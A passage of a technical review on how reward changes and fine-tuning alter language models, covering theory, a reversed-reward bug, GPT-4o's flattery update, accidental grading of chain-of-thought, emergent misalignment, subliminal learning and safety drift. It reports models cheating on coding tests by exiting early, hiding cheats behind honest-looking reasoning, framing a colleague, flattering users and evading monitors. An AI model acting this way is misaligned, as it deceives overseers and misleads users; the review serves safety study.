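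These results are theorems about the best policy, but Xu also offers interpretations of reported incidents in which coding models cheated and then learned to hide it, reasoning models became worse at following instructions, and models became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Xu concedes that the size of the reward change in the coding case is unknown. A large change can alter the best policy even when no other policy was nearly as good, so the incidents do not show that a small change caused a jump.

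Xu ran a more direct experiment, training a 72-billion-parameter model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Slightly modifying only the safety reward model greatly changed scores on a range of safety and values tests, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. However, Xu does not express the modification as a value of δ. The comparison also uses only one trained model for each setting, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the difference.

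### What training reaches

The best policy can jump without a similar jump in the trained model. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score for each answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Policy gradient methods follow the gradient of the expected reward, so they change each score at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. If answers A and B start with equal probability and have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.1 raise the probability of A to only about 62 per cent. If B's reward is 1.01 instead, the same training lowers the probability of A to about 38 per cent. The best policy switches from always choosing A to always choosing B, but the trained policy still gives substantial probability to both.

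We also can't infer much about how far the parameters move from the stability of the best policy. Without a penalty, no finite parameters are optimal, because giving an answer a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite difference in scores. With a penalty, the scores log π₀(y) + r(y)/τ are optimal, and changing the reward by at most δ moves each score by at most δ/τ. There is no such formula for a neural network's parameters, because all answers share them and many parameter vectors give the same policy.

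The bound on the best policy is still useful if training gets close to that policy. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves that a penalty makes the remaining shortfall shrink exponentially. The proof requires exact gradients and scores that are linear in suitable fixed features, and the rate depends on the starting parameters. Zhang and colleagues show how to allow for unfinished training. If every log-probability in the trained policies is within e of its optimal value, the bound becomes 2δ/τ + 2e. With δ = 0.1, τ = 1 and e = 0.5, the largest factor by which a probability can change rises from 1.22 to 3.3.

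Training can also be so slow that it ends far from the best policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the starting policy's answers. Reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the starting policy is likely to produce. The same reward model may work well for another starting policy if its scores for that policy's likely answers differ more.

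A reward change can greatly alter the outcome of training even if the best policy stays the same. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a best answer with reward 1, a mediocre one with reward 0.8, and others with reward −1. If the best answer is rare enough at the start, training first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer. It then stalls, because the gradient almost vanishes when one answer has nearly all the probability. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1 lets training go directly to the best answer, and the time saved can be arbitrarily long. This result assumes that the answers share no features. If the best and mediocre answers are very similar, the same change can prevent training from ever reaching the best one.

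Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. In some other cases, only the half rewards worked.

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, so chance affects which answers are reinforced. Suppose two correct answers each have a probability of 10 per cent, and the first group of eight samples includes only one of them. That answer gains probability, so it is more likely to appear in the next group and gain again. Two runs with the same reward can therefore settle on different answers. A small reward change that affects an early update could also change which answer a run settles on.

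However, the effect of a temporary change in reward may fade. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) studies a method that improves a model's answers at test time without changing its parameters. If the step sizes shrink as c/t, with c small enough, the expected effect of a one-off reward shift on the later policy falls to zero.

### Rewards that agree only on average

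The 2δ/τ bound requires two rewards to be close on every answer, but developers usually measure their average difference over answers that the current model tends to give. Suppose two rewards both give 0 to every answer, except that one mistakenly gives 10 to a nonsensical answer that the reference policy produces once in a million times. Their average difference is only 0.00001. Under the faulty reward, the best policy gives the nonsensical answer 2 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and 99.8 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5. Random errors in the reward partly cancel, but optimisation makes an answer more likely when its reward is mistakenly high.

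Limiting the range of the rewards reduces the danger. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum can multiply an answer's reference probability by at most exp(1/τ), so its average error is at most exp(1/τ) times that of the reference policy. This factor is 2.7 at τ = 1 but about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, so when the penalty is weak, the bound allows a large average error under the penalised optimum even if the average error under the reference policy is tiny.

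Reward models trained on human preferences have this problem because optimising the policy changes which answers they must score. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) therefore includes a separate term in its error bound for the difference between the answers the reward model was trained on and those the current policy produces.

Limiting training time gives some protection, because each answer contributes to the policy gradient in proportion to its probability, so a reward error on a rare answer has little effect at first. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on answers that are improbable enough at the start, the trained policies stay close for a limited time. The condition becomes exponentially stricter with training time. If the rewards differ by at most 1, the feature vectors have length at most 1, and 1 per cent of the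 probability is allowed to move, those answers must have a total starting probability below about 9 × 10⁻⁷ for a training time of 1 (the step size multiplied by the number of steps), and below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for a training time of 2. The proof uses exact gradients. With sampling, a run that draws 100,000 answers from the starting policy has only about a 10 per cent chance of drawing the nonsensical answer. Testing a reward in one run can therefore miss an error that the policy learns to exploit in another.

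A KL penalty can fail when rewards have no upper limit. A reward is heavy-tailed if extreme scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that, with such a reward, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². Raising the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds about 20 to the average reward but only about 0.00015 to the KL divergence. If those extreme scores are errors, the answers are no better on average.

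The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. The highest-scoring text their search found was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of answers would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. They prove that the best policy under the KL penalty improves the true quality of answers when the errors are light-tailed and independent of that quality, though they doubt that real errors are independent.

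Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it gives the best answer the highest score on a fixed set of examples. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy on this test with how much the language models improved, as judged by a separate reward model. The correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Ignoring mistakes on answers that score below the policy's average, which training tends to suppress anyway, usually raised the correlations, but they stayed below 0.4.

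## What happened when language models were trained on altered objectives

Developers have accidentally trained large language models on the wrong objective several times, and researchers have done so on purpose. The developers' accounts of the accidents describe only the models' behaviour, but a few of the deliberate experiments also examined the parameters.

### A reversed reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to continue book excerpts in a happy tone. They used a reward learned from human ratings and a KL penalty for departing from the original model. A bug introduced by a code change then reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both reversed, training rewarded negative text while keeping it close to natural language.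 The raters had instructions to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

The bug, a small change to the code, greatly changed the objective. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the original model and have rewards of 1 and −1. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.5, the best policy gives the better answer 98 per cent of the time if the reward has the correct sign and 2 per cent of the time if the sign is reversed. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not keep its content acceptable.

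### An extra reward in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become overly flattering and agreeable. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

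OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. The theory of reward changes predicts that a small bonus can decide between nearly tied answers. But outsiders don't know how heavily the new reward was weighted, so they can't tell whether a small change had a large effect or the change itself was large.

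### Graders that saw the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, training may teach a model to leave such signs out, so developers generally try to hide the reasoning from the programs and models that assign rewards.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. This code sometimes included reward models trained on human preferences. The error affected office work, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and later turned out to have affected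 7.8 per cent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance on mathematics problems, which suggests that it was not hiding information in the exact wording. In another, the model had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of cases with long reasoning, compared with about zero for earlier models. Both tests examined the finished model, so they can't separate the effect of the error from that of the rest of training.

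OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though this may refer to only part of its training. OpenAI tested the effect in several ways:

- It compared grades given with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference.
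- It tracked a score for how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected training.
- It retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It deliberately graded reasoning in separate experiments, and several properties of the reasoning did not change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model.

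Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation that studies AI safety, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimates that the tests removed 80 per cent of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for the tests to detect. For example, if the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while its overall score stayed the same. Such episodes would make up about 15 in every million (the review gives ten times this figure, apparently by mistake). The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3 per cent that training suppressed something of this kind.

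Under the convex growth bound, tiny effects on individual grades can add up over training. If a gradient gap of Δ occurs in a fraction f of T steps, the parameters can move by up to αfTΔ, so even an undetectable gap may matter in a long enough run. Outsiders would find it hard to estimate the total effect because the amount of training is commercially sensitive.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is more critical of Anthropic. It points to an earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples. It argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the later error. Such a check would miss an error with a rate of 8 per cent about once in 4,000 attempts, but would miss one with a rate of 0.01 per cent 99 times in 100. Developers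 could also automatically alter the reasoning in random episodes and see whether the reward changes. Redwood suspects that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, but doubts that these accidents are the main cause.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, at about 5 per cent.

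Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which a count of altered examples does not measure.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model with a single rank-1 adapter in one layer. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of two vectors. One of these vectors changed direction sharply during a short part of training, at about the time the model learned to misbehave broadly.

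The same group later trained models to give bad advice in only one subject, by penalising changes in their behaviour on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that the broad solution, in which the model misbehaves across subjects, reached a lower training loss than the narrow one and was more robust to perturbations of the parameters. Gradient descent may therefore lead to general misbehaviour because it is an easier way to fit the narrow data.

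Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach other minima by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run with better broad behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. They also compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The changes overlapped moderately to strongly, which helps explain how narrow training can affect distant topics. Activations reflect the model's processing of particular inputs, so they do not show how far the parameters moved.

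### Misalignment from exploiting a reward

Models can also learn broad misbehaviour from reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and tools.

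Olmo and GPT-OSS models were trained on difficult programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. For instance, a program could exit with a success code before the tests ran. In one version, the prompt included a description of the loopholes and an instruction not to use them. In another, the models were first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, and the prompt did not mention the loopholes.

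With the loopholes described in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat at most penalty strengths. After training on documents, only the two Olmo models did. These are the results for some of the runs that learned to cheat:

| Model | Source of information | KL penalty weight | Average misalignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 0 | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 0.02 | 4.3% | 18% |
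| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 0 | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, first seed | Documents | 0 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | Documents | 0 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | Documents | 0 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | Documents | 0 | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from one or two tests, especially one in which the model could frame a colleague. For Olmo 7B trained on documents, part of the increase may not come from cheating, because a comparison model trained without the loopholes also became slightly more misaligned. In Olmo 32B and the largest GPT-OSS model, the documents alone raised the score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. For comparison, fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, following Betley and colleagues, raised its average score by about 4 percentage points.

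The KL penalty did not reliably prevent cheating. In two pairs of runs, one with each Olmo model, a penalty weight of 0.02 made the written reasoning less honest. The models described a genuine attempt to solve the problem and then submitted a cheat, which they mentioned more often without the penalty. One possible reason is that the KL divergence adds up over all the tokens a model writes, and the reasoning is often much longer than the code for a cheat. A model can keep the penalty low by leaving its usual reasoning almost unchanged and altering only the code.

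Golechha and colleagues observed more misalignment in Olmo 32B when they trained it without the penalty, but their table shows almost no difference for Olmo 7B. They do not claim that the penalty causes dishonest reasoning, because they compared few runs. They measured the KL divergence between outputs but did not report parameter distances.

### Learning from unrelated outputs

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model by training on the teacher's outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and proved a theorem about when it must occur.

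Both models start from the same parameters θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own objective, which moves its parameters by d. The student then takes one small step to imitate some of the teacher's outputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the parameters at θ₀. For squared error, the argument goes as follows:

1. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately Jd.
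2. A gradient step of size α on the imitation loss moves the student by s = αJᵀJd.
3. The dot product s·d equals α‖Jd‖², which is never negative, so the student cannot move in the opposite direction to the teacher.
4. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by −2α‖Jd‖² + α²‖JᵀJd‖². This is negative if Jd is not zero and α is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ.
5. The teacher moved in the direction that reduces its own loss fastest. If Jd is not zero, s has a positive component in that direction, so a small enough step reduces the teacher's loss for the student too.

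*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same expansion of the squared distance. The proof holds for inputs on any subject, as long as the teacher's change affects the imitated outputs (Jd is not zero).

For example, a model might have parameters a, b and c, all starting at zero, with a main output of a + b and an auxiliary output of b + c. A teacher trained to raise the main output moves a and b to 0.1, which makes its main output 0.2 and its auxiliary output 0.1. A student with the same starting parameters imitates only the auxiliary output, with a step size of 0.5. Its b and c rise to 0.05, which matches the teacher's auxiliary output exactly and also raises the student's main output to 0.05. The distance between the student's parameters and the teacher's falls from 0.141 to 0.122.

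If the student instead starts with c = 1, the same training lowers b and c by 0.45, and the main output falls to −0.45. The student's parameters still move closer to the teacher's, from a distance of 1.01 to 0.78, but its main output moves in the wrong direction. A shrinking parameter distance therefore does not prove that a student is acquiring the teacher's trait. The theorem rules this case out when the student and teacher start from the same parameters and the training steps are small.

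### From one step to full training

The theorem covers only the first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that larger changes in the teacher at first make the signal clearer but can reduce the share of the change that a student recovers over many steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to longer training. Part of each update still helps with the teacher's task, but the influence of other training examples and the drift of the parameters add terms that may not help.

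In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested full training on handwritten digits. The teacher learned to classify digits with ten outputs, while three extra outputs received no training. A student with the same starting parameters then learned to imitate only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Across 100 seeds, the student classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, although it had never trained on a digit or a label.

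The gradients for imitating the teacher and for classifying digits had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is about four times the typical size for two random directions in a network with 270,000 parameters. The dot product of the two gradients was positive on 78 per cent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, while imitation of the three outputs barely changed. The weak but persistent alignment between the gradients therefore caused most or all of the transfer.

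Adding a temporary KL penalty to keep the student's extra outputs close to their original values slowed the transfer early on, but final accuracy was still 49.0 per cent. Removing the shared component worked much better, but requires knowing the unwanted trait in advance.

Li and colleagues find that more of the teacher's change reaches the student when there are more extra outputs. They explain that random noise works better than real images because it activates a wider range of features in the shared layers.

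### Subliminal learning in language models

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano (the teacher) to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a copy that lacked the instruction (the student) on 10,000 of these sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that a student can recover the teacher's bias from patterns in the numbers only if the two models have similar internal structures.

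The theorem does not directly explain this result, because the teacher and student began with identical parameters and differed only in the instruction, so fine-tuning moved the student away from the teacher's parameters. The student may instead have learned parameters that reproduce the instruction's effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares how such instructions changed a model's activations with how training changed its students' activations. For 30 students with six traits, the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.63, and the students moved 26 per cent of the way along the teacher's direction.

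The optimiser also matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that, in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, subliminal learning appeared with Adam and low-rank adapters, which restrict fine-tuning to a small set of directions. It did not appear when all the parameters were trained, or with plain SGD, even when SGD reached a similarly low training loss. The theorem assumes a plain gradient step, but it guarantees only the sign of the first effect, so a real model may show no noticeable change.

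### Drift back towards pre-training

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a language model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, a step called alignment. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that further fine-tuning tends to return the model to its pre-training behaviour, a property they call elasticity. Their theorem compares how well a model compresses, or equivalently predicts, the pre-training data and the alignment data. Further training on a small third dataset changes performance on each of these at a rate inversely proportional to its size. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, performance on the alignment data changes about 1,000 times faster than performance on the pre-training data.

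The theorem assumes a simplified compression scheme, a particular distribution of responses and a model that fits all the data jointly. A gradient argument gives the same ratio. If a model minimises the combined loss on n₁ and n₂ examples, then n₁∇F₁ + n₂∇F₂ = 0. If the second dataset is smaller, a small parameter change therefore affects its average loss n₁/n₂ times as much as that of the larger one, and in the opposite direction. Changes that worsen the model on alignment data would then slightly improve it on pre-training data. However, real alignment happens after pre-training, not jointly with it, so neither argument describes the actual training process.

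In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones (forwards) and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. In one comparison, for Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. This is weak evidence of a pull towards pre-training, because the two directions use different texts, and the earlier version's outputs may be easier to predict.

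Researchers fine-tuned language models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models trained on more good examples had better scores before the second stage, but their scores fell faster during it and ended up worse. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pre-training. These experiments measured losses and behaviour, so they do not show whether the parameters returned towards their pre-training values.

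Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the training examples that cause the drift. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless instruction examples, chosen by the size of their gradients. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Largest gradients | Random choice | Medium gradients |
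|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients often required short answers, unlike the long ones the aligned models tended to give. After training on these examples, the models' outputs were closer to those of the pre-trained model, as elasticity predicts. For Qwen, the KL divergence from the pre-trained model was 0.14 after training on these examples and 0.18 after training on examples with medium gradients. Clipping large gradients was not enough to prevent the loss of safety, so the size of the updates cannot be the only cause.

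Bach and colleagues also measured how far the parameters could move in random directions before safety failed. Fine-tuning on large gradients left a smaller safe region than fine-tuning on medium ones.

A more direct test compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned parameters back to the pre-trained ones, using only the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones. The middle layers showed no meaningful difference. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a positive similarity supports the theory only if the comparison uses the direction of the update rather than the gradient itself. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.
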